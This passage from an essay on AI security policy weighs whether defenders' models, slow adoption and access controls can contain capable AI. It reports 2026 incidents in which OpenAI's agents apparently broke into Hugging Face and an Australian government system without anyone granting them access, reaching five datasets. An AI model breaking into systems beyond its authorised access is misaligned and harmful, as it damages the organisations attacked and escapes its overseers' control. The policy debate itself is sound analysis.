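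Others reply that defenders will have AI systems as good as the attackers'. Whether this holds depends on how far private models are ahead of public ones and how quickly defenders put theirs to use. Pistillo cites a May 2026 report in which METR found that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. That is a short gap, but METR could not have measured the lead of a team nobody knew about.

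Hugging Face, a technology company, noticed the attack by OpenAI's agents within days. The agents' other victim, the Australian government, did not notice the break-in at all and then left the warning unread for a day and a half. Australia is a rich country with a cybersecurity agency, so many poorer governments would probably do worse. Good defensive models can protect old portals only after somebody installs them there.

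Narayanan and Kapoor give a third reply in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's effects on society to take decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. They also think people can limit what an AI system has the power to do, however capable it is. On this view, governments should make society more resilient rather than try to keep models out of people's hands. This view needs evidence that adoption stays slow in hospitals, power grids and armies, and that access controls hold even against capable systems.

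Supporters could point out that the 2026 incidents did limited damage. The only customer content the agents reached at Hugging Face was five datasets, and the company repaired its systems as it would after an ordinary attack. But the agents got in without anyone deciding to give them access, so the victims' slow adoption did not protect them. AI companies also seem to adopt their own systems much faster than other organisations. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI was writing most of the company's code. A small team using its own model in secret would not need anyone's approval.
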